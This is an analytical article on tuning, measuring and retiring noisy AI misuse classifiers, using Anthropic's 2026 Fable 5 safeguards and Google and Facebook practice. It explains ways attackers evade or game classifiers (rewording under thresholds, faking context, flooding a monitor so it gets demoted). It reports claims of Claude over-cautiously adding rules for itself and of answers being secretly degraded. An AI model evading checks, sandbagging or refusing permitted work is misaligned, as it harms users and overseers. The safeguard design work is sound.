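| Retire | No score band returns more than it costs, and the classifier has no credible deterrence or insurance value | Other safeguards make 95% of the catches, and flags in every band return about $2 |

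## Tuning a noisy classifier instead of removing it

Tuning suits a classifier that does more good than harm overall but raises many false flags. The operator can move the threshold, rewrite the definition of harm, add a second stage, give the classifier more of the conversation, make the response to a flag less severe, or let verified users do more. Which of these will help depends on why the flags are false. Raising the threshold does little if a biology classifier gives its top score to questions about blood tests. Retraining won't help a classifier distinguish a penetration tester's request for an exploit from an attacker's if the wording is identical.

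Anthropic used most of these methods on Claude Fable 5 and its successors between June and November 2026. It published more figures about the blocks it removed than about the harmful requests that may now get through.

### Moving the threshold

An engineer can change a threshold in minutes, without new training data, and change it back just as fast. In the running example, raising the threshold to drop the 5,000 lowest-scoring flags removes 4,998 false alarms but lets two harmful conversations through.

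Two misses is probably an underestimate, because the count comes from past traffic and attackers adapt. Raising the threshold makes it easier to reword a request until it gets through. If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an attacker whose request first scores 0.95 has to lower the score by 0.15 instead of 0.45.

Anthropic also says it can adjust the size of its safety margin. Besides catching borderline requests, the margin limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour just past the boundary. The answer an attacker gets this way is probably harmless if the margin is wide, but may be dangerous if it is narrow. An operator who shrinks the margin to please users should repeat the jailbreak tests, since the old results no longer apply.

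### Rewriting the definition

When a classifier keeps flagging the same harmless topic, the operator can exempt the topic in its written rules, generate new training examples of text that should and shouldn't be flagged under those rules, and retrain the classifier. The operator then needs to set the threshold again, because a retrained classifier may score the same text differently.

Suppose 6,000 of the 9,999 false flags in the running example are health questions, and the new rules remove 90% of them, or 5,400 false flags. If three of the 90 harmful conversations the classifier used to catch were worded as health questions, it could now miss up to three of them. Precision would still roughly double, from 0.9% to 1.9%. The classifier could miss more harmful conversations later, since anyone who learns about the exemption can word requests to fit it.

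The number of false positives can also fall because the company changes its policy on what to block. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 requests, 30 of which ask for help finding software vulnerabilities. The company decides to allow such requests and retrains the classifier, and the total falls by 60%, to 40. The policy change accounts for 30 of the 60 blocks removed. Blocks on the other requests fell from 70 to 40, or by 43%, and only that drop could show that the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

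### Adding a second stage

An operator can add a slower, more accurate classifier that rechecks whatever the first one flags. If the second classifier in the running example confirms 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, the number of flags falls from 10,089 to about 585, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 15%. But the system now catches about 86 harmful conversations instead of 90, because the second classifier can only remove flags.

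The operator can recover those detections by lowering the first threshold, since a false positive there no longer affects a user. Suppose the first stage passes 10% of all traffic to the second, which flags 0.5% of what it receives. The system then flags 10% × 0.5% = 0.05% of traffic. If the first stage passes on 98% of harmful conversations and the second flags 92% of those, the combined detection rate is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%.

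| | All traffic | Passed on by stage one | Flagged by stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Harmful | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 99,902 | 410 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.01% | 0.1% | 18% |

The two-stage system catches as many harmful conversations as the original classifier, with 410 false flags instead of 9,999. It can also be much cheaper than running the better stage-two classifier on every conversation. If stage two costs ten times as much per conversation as stage one and runs on 10% of conversations, the two-stage system costs 1 + (10% × 10) = 2 units per conversation, compared with 10 for stage two alone.

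Multiplying the two detection rates works only if the operator measured the 92% on harmful conversations that stage one had passed on. If the 92% covers all harmful conversations, the combined rate could be from 90% to 92%, depending on how many of the same conversations both stages miss. The range is much wider for weaker stages. Two stages that each catch 75% of all harmful conversations could have a combined rate from 50% to 75%, while multiplication gives 56%.

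The same mistake is more serious for false positives, because harmless text that confuses one classifier often confuses the other. Suppose stage two wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic when it runs alone. An operator who multiplied this by the 10% of traffic that stage one forwards would expect about 50 false flags per million conversations. The table shows 410, because stage one forwards the difficult cases, such as a lecture on the history of anthrax, and stage two wrongly flags 0.41% of the conversations it receives.

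An attacker may need to fool only one of the stages. Harmful text that gets past stage one never reaches the better classifier, so improving stage two can't raise the detection rate above 98%. Fooling stage two alone is also enough if it makes the final decision by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' system partly prevents this by combining the two scores, so a high score from the probe still counts against a request that the second classifier rates as safe.

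### Reading more of the conversation

Many false flags come from judging a request without its history. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 treated a simple request to access a cloud server as high-risk and rerouted it, although Fable had set up the cloud account. A classifier that considered that setup might have let the request through.

How much the history helps the classifier depends on how easily an attacker can fake it. A year of ordinary use on the same account is much harder to fake than a server setup pasted into a session. Suppose one in 100 requests to access a server is malicious, and half of legitimate sessions begin with the user setting up that server, but only 5% of malicious ones do. Seeing the setup then cuts the odds that the request is malicious tenfold, to about one in 1,000. If attackers learn to paste in a fake setup and half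 of their sessions include one, the setup no longer helps the classifier tell them apart from legitimate users, and the probability goes back to one in 100.

A longer context can add false flags too, since one alarming passage in a file may keep triggering the classifier for the rest of the session. It also reduces privacy when it extends beyond a single conversation, because the company has to store the earlier requests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' traffic on its most capable models. It said the purpose was to detect attacks that spread across many requests and to find and reduce false positives.

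### Softening the consequence

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them lowers the cost of each false positive, but not the number. By the threshold formula, it also justifies flagging more requests. If a miss costs $5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $20, the operator should refuse requests with more than about a 0.4% chance of being harmful. If using the weaker model costs the user only $2, the threshold drops to 0.04%. This calculation assumes that the fallback prevents as much harm as a refusal, which is true only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help. The operator has to recheck that each time it upgrades the weaker model.

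Anthropic's benchmarks give some idea of what users lose to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Claude Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted. The gap is averaged over all tasks, so the loss on the interrupted ones must have been larger. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task that its safeguards interrupted. A fallback that works well in a chat may therefore be as bad as a refusal when an agent is partway through a task.

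OpenAI now uses a delay for a further check, which makes the user wait but doesn't reduce quality. Users can adjust to either approach as long as they know it has been used.

### Fable 5's launch and the hidden restriction

Shortly before releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced early access to its Mythos models for selected organisations doing defensive work. In that announcement, it called making cybersecurity safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". For the Fable 5 release, it favoured strength over precision. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and the user was notified.

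On earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but for Fable 5 it rerouted most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that the narrow block was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

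Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that its two-stage system flagged while running in shadow mode, because a session contains many requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of 20-request sessions would include one. The session rate is also an average across all users, and a working biologist would have seen fallbacks far more often.

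The evidence on detection at launch was about cybersecurity. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. The launch announcement included no comparable figures for biology.

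The announcement also didn't mention a fourth restriction. On page 13 of the system card, the long safety document released with the model, Anthropic said it would degrade answers to requests that appeared to target the development of frontier language models, and that users wouldn't see this happening. Understanding AI reports that AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

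The critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Because of the secrecy, academics who benchmark the model or use it in public-interest research couldn't know whether they were getting its real answers. Lambert wrote that a model which gets less intelligent without telling him is misaligned. A critic quoted by Fortune objected to the restriction, arguing that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress.

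Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic held that rivals shouldn't use Fable 5 to build competing systems, which its terms of service already prohibited. The company had also expected a hidden safeguard to cause fewer false positives.

Late on June 10, Anthropic replaced the hidden degradation with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. This answered the first objection but not the second, because Anthropic still targeted requests for help with training frontier models, and people who made them still got a weaker model.

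### The July redeployment

Two days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional cybersecurity classifier.

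Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how much more often. This change was in addition to the enlarged safety margin, which Anthropic had set for the June release and explained publicly only when the model returned.

By the test in the previous section, the extra classifier seems hard to justify. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocking the technique therefore withheld almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had developed the classifier with the government while both models were offline. If the classifier helped persuade the government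 to lift the controls, its main benefit was that people could use Fable 5 at all. An operator can reasonably accept a noisy classifier for such a reason, but should record the reason so that someone reviews the classifier once the pressure has passed.

In early July, Anthropic published the definitions behind its cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
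|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
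| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, patching, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Publishing the definitions lets outsiders tell whether a block was intended or a mistake. It also helps attackers, who can see which kinds of work to imitate.

The definitions don't always match what users are told to expect. The July list counts reverse-engineering malware as benign. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the company's generally available models, and advised professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification. Anthropic may have changed the definition or been warning about false positives. An outsider would need to know which to calculate an error rate for this work.

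### The August retraining

Biology users had meanwhile waited two months for their classifier to be retrained. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and that the safeguards had stopped some people's sessions in the middle of harmless tasks. When Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so the change helped patients, students and clinicians far more than it helped laboratories.

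Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, it said the safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all of the fallbacks had come from such requests.

The difference matters for safety. If the 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, it could have come entirely from harmless requests only if these made up at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks. That is plausible, because at launch the classifier caught almost every biology query. If harmless requests made up only 70%, at least 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks would have been for requests that the classifier was supposed to catch and now lets through.

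Neither description shows how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old one raised 100,000 biology flags a month, of which 50 were harmful, and the new one raises 15,000. If it still catches all 50, precision rises from 0.05% to 0.33%. If it catches only 25, precision still rises, to 0.17%. Users and reviewers would see a clear improvement in both cases, even though in the second the new classifier misses half of the harmful requests the old one caught.

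Anthropic said only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. A company may have good reason to withhold a detection rate, because publishing a weakness can help attackers. It could still report whether the rate changed on a fixed set of harmful requests, without revealing which requests got through.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. In the announcement's summary, it described this as 60% fewer false positives. The two aren't equivalent, because part of the reduction came from a new policy that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The baseline was the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those included the July classifier, some of the reduction may only have reversed the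 increase in false positives which that classifier had caused.

Anthropic commissioned tests of the new safeguards from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the security company Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. That is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary harmful requests get through.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity. The September figure covered only Claude Code sessions, while the November one also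 covered two other products, so the two may not be comparable. If they are, cybersecurity blocks had fallen by about 84% since Fable 5.

| Change | Reported effect on blocking | Reported evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|
| June: launch of Fable 5 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of outside testing, for cybersecurity only |
| July: extra cybersecurity classifier | More false flags on coding, no figure | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
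| August: biology retraining | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on harmful content |
| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | No jailbreak found in the most severe category |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | As robust as before, according to Anthropic |

In July, Anthropic gave a figure for detection but not for the added false positives. From August onwards, it gave figures for how much blocking fell but described detection only in general terms. The table includes no detection rates for the same harmful requests before and after a change. The improvements may be real, but these announcements alone don't show whether a classifier became more accurate or just more lenient.

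### Limits without a classifier

Anthropic also changed how it restricts help with AI development. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures, so that performance stayed close to Claude Opus 5.5's. This limit produces no flags, so nobody can count its false positives. Anthropic also can't lift it by verifying users, because vetted users of Mythos 5.2 get the same underlying model.

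In late November, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* (2026) reports that Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had a contract with Anthropic, said Claude tried to spoil AI research at every stage. He built a tool to keep his work away from Claude. Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking company, posted logs in which Claude appeared to block an engineer's attempt to match people by ethnicity and skin colour.

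Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company degrades answers about AI research, but acknowledged that it had done so for the first two days after Fable 5's launch and called that a mistake. He blamed many of the complaints on over-caution. In a long task, Claude may write extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. According to Infobae, he suggested that users ask Claude to review those rules and delete the unnecessary ones while Anthropic works on a fix.

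Arbus's explanation has some support, since Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its internal work and in Opus 5.5, which it hadn't trained with the new limits. But that evidence also comes from Anthropic. The users' evidence was weak as well. Drew Breunig, another startup founder, pointed out that questioning a chatbot about its motives proves nothing, because it will nearly always apologise. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, and cited the limits on Fable 5.2.

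Retraining a safety classifier wouldn't fix over-caution, because no classifier causes it. An operator who receives a complaint like Schirano's should first check the log to see whether a classifier fired. Users who see a visible notice know immediately that one did, but they can infer from the lack of a notice that none fired only if they believe the company always shows one. The hidden restriction lasted about two days, but it still made Anthropic's denial harder to believe five months later.

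### Wider access for verified users

Retraining can't help with requests that are dangerous from one person and legitimate from another. For those, the company has to find out who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for security professionals. Anthropic reorganised its scheme in October 2026, replacing a single level of access with three. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes the tiers:

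- Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities. It is open to security teams, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks. It is for organisations only, and deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems remain subject to blocks.
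- Specialized Access is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Anthropic tested the tiers on Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each setting.

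| Setting | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

These results measure how permissive each tier is but not how accurate its classifier is, because every trial used the same ten challenges and only the user's level of access changed. A classifier that blocked everything would also have blocked all 50 trials in the first row, and one that was switched off would also have blocked none in the last. To measure accuracy, Anthropic would have to test each tier on both work it permits and work it forbids. For Red Team Access, that might mean 50 authorised penetration tests and 50 attempts to deploy ransomware. If the classifier blocked none of the penetration tests and 48 of the ransomware attempts, that would show it can distinguish between them.

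The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Defense Access doesn't cover simulated attacks, so most of its 46 blocks were probably intended. The four completed trials could be misses, or the model could have solved those challenges using only permitted steps. The first row is also weaker evidence than its 50 blocks might suggest, because five attempts at the same challenge aren't independent. With only ten different challenges, the share of such tasks that get past the classifier could be as high as about 26%.

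In the Red Team Access tier, Opus 5.5 finished 34 of 50 trials, or 68%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 67.6% for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark with no safeguards, so on these tasks an approved red team gets essentially the same capability as it would from the unguarded model.

Much of the protection therefore depends on the approval process, which judges applicants instead of requests. It can reject legitimate users or approve attackers, and approving an attacker is more serious than missing a single harmful request. Without approval, an attacker who needs 50 requests to complete an operation has to get every one past the classifier. If they deceive the reviewers or steal an approved account, they may face no blocks on most of the work.

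Some of Anthropic's conditions address these risks. Organisations must attest to security controls for their tier, and holders of Defense Access have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login. By default, Anthropic keeps data to look for misuse, and people review the automated flags. It can also narrow or withdraw access. For verified users, Anthropic has replaced much of its blocking with monitoring, which can stop an operation only if a reviewer acts in time.

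The approval process also produces false positives. A self-employed penetration tester with a signed contract can't get Red Team Access, because individuals are eligible only for Defense Access. Anthropic may also turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it considers them more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. A security company needs separate approval to use its access on customers' systems. The classifier's false-positive rate doesn't include these refusals. The number of rejected applications will also understate how many legitimate users are excluded, because people who know they are ineligible won't apply.

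Biologists waited longer for access than security teams. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a separate life sciences programme, and its most advanced biology capabilities were available only to a set of US organisations. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2. Until a company has such a programme running, even good retraining of its classifier won't end the false positives that matter most to professionals, because the company doesn't define them as errors.

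## Setting removal rules in advance, as software teams do

Once a noisy classifier is in use, the engineers who built it want to keep it, while the people who read its flags want it removed. Some software teams avoid much of this argument by agreeing, before a check goes live, how many false alarms it may raise and what will happen if it raises more. Their checks look for bugs rather than misuse, so an AI company would have to adapt parts of the approach.

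### Why programmers abandon noisy tools

A static analysis tool reads a program's source code without running it and warns about likely bugs. One check at Google looks for a common mistake in formatting dates and, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, would have caught the bug behind a large outage at Twitter. The article also notes that developers may ignore warnings because the tool is often wrong, because they don't understand the warnings, because the warnings arrive outside their normal work, or because the bugs would take too much effort to fix.

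Google learned this from three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a bug-finding tool for Java. In 2006 it put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week going through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%. Many described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. Google then showed the warnings during code review, when a second programmer checks a proposed change. It stopped doing so in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

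Facebook's experience with its analysis tool, Infer, shows how much the timing of warnings matters. The Infer team first ran the tool overnight on the company's Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting warnings to developers, who fixed almost none. When the team posted warnings during code review instead, developers fixed more than 70%. The tool and its rate of false warnings, which the team had put at under 20%, were the same both times. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the first batch was small and concerned older code, but the developers' explanations also suggest that timing mattered. A warning about old code made them drop what they were doing, and it often reached somebody who hadn't written the code. During code review, the developer who receives the warning is already working on that code. If Facebook had judged Infer by its first results, it might have scrapped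 a tool that only needed to deliver its warnings at a different time.

Coverity, a company that sells a static analysis tool, found that when more than 30% of warnings were false, users could easily start ignoring the tool. Once they distrusted it, they also labelled real but complicated bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false warnings below 20% for its established checks, and usually accepted missing some real bugs to do so. For many years it offered no checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because many users couldn't follow the explanations. Facebook kept its own concurrency check even though developers fixed only about half of what it reported. The developers said they valued the reports because such bugs are hard to track down.

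### Google's rule for Tricorder

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the system Google built after these failures. Tricorder runs programs called analysers on proposed code changes and posts their warnings as comments during code review. Each analyser contains one or more checks, and teams across the company can contribute their own.

The people who write analysers and the developers who read the warnings mean different things by a false positive. Google uses the developers' meaning and defines an "effective false positive" as any warning that the developer chooses not to act on. This measure is closer to a dismissal rate than an error rate, because it includes correct warnings that developers ignore. It also leaves out mistaken warnings if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read.

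Every comment has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix", and authors can click "Apply fix" if the analyser has suggested one. The Tricorder team then calculates:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyser with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its writer has to show progress. If the rate is above 25%, the team may switch the analyser off immediately. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a stricter version from 2018, in which the team disables any analyser above 10% until its writer improves it. The team has rarely had to disable an analyser permanently, but on several occasions it has disabled one temporarily while the writer removed or revised the noisiest checks.

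Analyser writers accept these terms in what Google calls a "contract", which also lets the team disable an analyser if nobody fixes the faults that users report in it, or if it slows the whole system down. Before launch, at least 90% of a new analyser's warnings must point out a real issue. Google measures this by running the analyser over existing code and checking a sample of the warnings by hand. Writers can first try it on volunteers. Sadowski and colleagues say that writers are highly motivated to fix problems because they take pride in their work and face the threat of removal.

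One analyser, which checks Java documentation comments for errors, started on probation. Its writer got the rate below 10%, but in week 24 of 2014 a new bug sharply increased "Not useful" clicks. The writer traced the bug using the click logs and released a fix in week 33. Without a published limit and a weekly figure, the fault could have lasted much longer.

The overall rate of "Not useful" clicks fell from about 5% in late 2014 to 3% in January 2018, when developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and the other two buttons about 8,000 times. The removal rule may not have caused the fall, since Google was also improving the analysers in other ways.

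### What the clicks leave out

The not-useful rate covers only warnings that somebody clicked on. Suppose developers see 1,000 warnings, ask for fixes to 60, click "Not useful" on 5 and ignore the other 935. The rate is 5 ÷ 65, or 8%, so the analyser passes. But by Google's definition, as many as 94% of the warnings could be effective false positives. The true share would be lower, because developers often fix a problem in their own editor without clicking anything. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks an imperfect measure of quality but a good signal of annoyance. A company that applied the same formula to a misuse monitor would also have to count flags that reviewers never opened, because otherwise the monitor could pass simply because reviewers ignored its flags.

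Developers who do click to report a warning can also be wrong. About once a week, someone reported as incorrect a warning that they had passed too many values to a text-formatting function. Each time, the warning was correct and the developer had misunderstood what the function accepted. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the reports stopped. For another analyser, 75% of the faults users reported came from misreading the warning. A high rate of reports is therefore a reason to investigate a check, and rewording its message may be the easiest fix.

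When a check gets few clicks, its measured not-useful rate can also rise by chance. If the true rate is 5% and the check gets 20 clicks a week, the measured rate will reach 10% or more about one week in four. A fair rule needs a minimum number of clicks, or several bad weeks in a row. Google worries less about temporary rises in analysers that affect few developers.

One of the researchers chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, and it turned out to suit developers. Google varies the limit according to how much a false warning disrupts the person who receives it. Checks that can stop a program from being built must have essentially no effective false positives, because they halt everyone's work. Checks shown at code review may have up to 10%. Some security and privacy analyses need specialists to decide whether a warning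 is real, so Google hides their results by default and lets the specialist teams turn them on.

### Alerts that wake an engineer

Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running and take turns responding to urgent alerts, called pages. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* advises that every page should be urgent, concern a new problem, and need both thought and action, because an engineer can react with urgency only a few times a day. The team responsible for Bigtable, a storage system, once got so many alerts that it often missed problems that affected users. It turned off its email alerts and temporarily relaxed the performance target used to trigger pages, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

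Drawing on seven years of being on call, Ewaschuk writes in *My Philosophy on Alerting* that an alert is broken if it is right less than half the time, and that one that is wrong 10% of the time deserves another look. When engineers keep reporting that they looked and found nothing, he recommends removing the alert, demoting it or collecting the information some other way. He also recommends reviewing all pages every week. A new alert can go to a mailing list for a few days or weeks while the team sees how often it fires, but it shouldn't stay there, because people learn to ignore the list.

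Demoting an alert works only if it goes somewhere a person has to look. GitLab's *An impatient SRE's guide to deleting alerts* recommends turning alerts about slow problems, such as a security certificate that will soon expire, into tickets that someone handles in a day or two. Engineers silence an alert about a known fault and link to the planned repair, adjust the threshold of an alert that is too sensitive, and delete an alert that doesn't point to a real problem.

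Google also says that teams should consider removing alerting rules they rarely use, for instance less than once a quarter. This is sensible for outages because an alert on failed requests fires whatever the cause, so a team loses little by deleting a rarely used alert for one cause, such as a stopped database. Ewaschuk prefers alerts about symptoms that users experience to alerts about possible causes, except when the symptoms appear too late to do anything about the problem, as when a system runs out of storage.

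Serious misuse usually belongs in that exception, since the first visible symptom may be the attack itself. A monitor for a rare and severe harm can also go years without a correct flag and still be worth keeping in case that harm occurs. Even in software, rarely needed checks can be valuable. A Coverity engineer once wrote a simple check to get familiar with the system, and the company kept it because it saw no reason not to. The check found a flaw that let any local user take full control of a computer running the X Window System, which is widely used graphics software.

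### Quarantining tests that fail at random

Programmers also write automated tests, which run whenever someone changes the code. A flaky test passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others, so developers waste time looking for a bug they didn't introduce, but deleting the test would remove whatever protection it gives.

Microsoft's *Improving developer productivity via flaky test management* (2022) describes a system that reruns any test that fails. If the test passes the second time, the system labels it flaky, files a bug report and stops its failures from blocking anyone. The report goes to the test's owner or, if none is listed, to the developer who has recently changed the test most often. The test keeps running in quarantine, which amounts to shadow running. It returns to normal use when a developer closes the report, or automatically once it has been stable for a set period.

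By 2022 the system had found about 49,000 flaky tests and let through 160,000 sessions that random failures would have stopped. Those figures don't count the bugs that got through because nobody saw a quarantined test fail. Google quarantines tests in a similar way and warns that doing so could easily hide a real bug.

Removing flaky tests, which often fail when nothing is wrong with the code, carries a substantial risk of missing real bugs. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) studied Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and found that flaky tests revealed more than a third of all regression faults, which are bugs that a change introduces into working code. The paper recommends predicting which individual failures are flaky instead of which tests are. An operator can do the same with a noisy classifier by adding a second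 stage that rechecks each flag, instead of discounting everything the classifier raises.

### A removal rule in five parts

A team could combine these practices into a rule that it writes down before a check goes live.

1. Name an owner. One person answers for the check and has time to repair it. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, that alone is a reason to demote the check.
2. Set a trial period. The check first runs over past cases, then on live ones where only volunteers see the results. People label a random sample, and the check goes live only if it meets the limit.
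3. Publish a ceiling. Everyone affected knows the highest acceptable share of false alarms, who decides what counts as false, and how many verdicts the team needs before the figure counts.
4. Demote automatically. A check that stays above the ceiling stops interrupting people but keeps running, and nobody has to win an argument first.
5. Provide a route back. The rule states what the owner has to show for the check to return, and by what date the team will retire it if that doesn't happen.

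Under the fourth part, a noisy check is removed unless its owner makes the case for keeping it, so nobody else has to argue for its removal. This is a good default when a missed problem does little harm, as is usually true at Google, where most code runs on the company's own servers and engineers can easily release a fix after a bug has shipped. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that the trade-offs may be very different for people who work on aircraft, medical devices or device drivers.

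### What changes for misuse classifiers

Developers can reject a correct warning about their own code every week, even though they have the code on the screen and know what it is meant to do. Reviewers' dismissals are even less suitable as the measure of whether flags are false, because reviewers often can't tell from a flagged conversation why the user was asking. The removal rule should instead use a second reader's labels on a random sample of flags, plus planted cases to show whether reviewers are paying attention.

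A misuse classifier also has fewer safeguards after it than static analysis does. Testing and human code review may still catch a bug that static analysis misses, and engineers can fix it later, but a company can't take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has them.

Unlike bugs, attackers adapt to the tool that looks for them, and an automatic removal rule gives them something new to attack. At the costs assumed earlier, the monitor in the running example breaks even at 90,000 flags, and it currently raises 10,089. Someone who sent 80,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous could push it past that point and get it demoted. This would be harder if the rule limited how many flags from one account count towards the ceiling, and if only the owner and reviewers could see the ceiling.

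The ceiling on false flags needs the biggest change. To keep false flags to 10% of all flags in the running example, a monitor that caught 90 harmful conversations could raise only 10 false flags in a million conversations, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The better classifier from the same example flags 0.05% of harmless conversations and would have to cut that rate fiftyfold. Raising the original monitor's threshold wouldn't meet the ceiling either, because 94% of even its 1,000 highest-scoring flags are false. A flat 10% ceiling would eliminate those flags, even though each costs $5 to review and averts an average of $300 in losses.

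Under the formula for a single flag, a ceiling that requires every flag to have a 90% chance of being correct is right only if a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss. That may be true of a warning about untidy code. For weapons or serious cyberattacks, a miss does at least thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm, so the operator should set the ceiling with the test described earlier.

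Facebook made a similar adjustment for Zoncolan, its tool for finding security and privacy flaws. The company tolerated more false positives where a missed bug could do more damage, and it routed warnings according to their reliability. The most reliable appeared on the programmer's proposed change, less certain ones went to a security engineer on call, and the rest went to a list that specialists searched. Over six months, Zoncolan found more severe flaws than either manual security reviews or outside researchers paid to report them. Facebook also used those two sources to count flaws that Zoncolan should have caught, and had found about 11. The not-useful rate doesn't count missed flaws. A rule that measures only unhelpful warnings will steadily favour checks that raise few warnings, so the owner of a misuse classifier should have to report known misses alongside false alarms.

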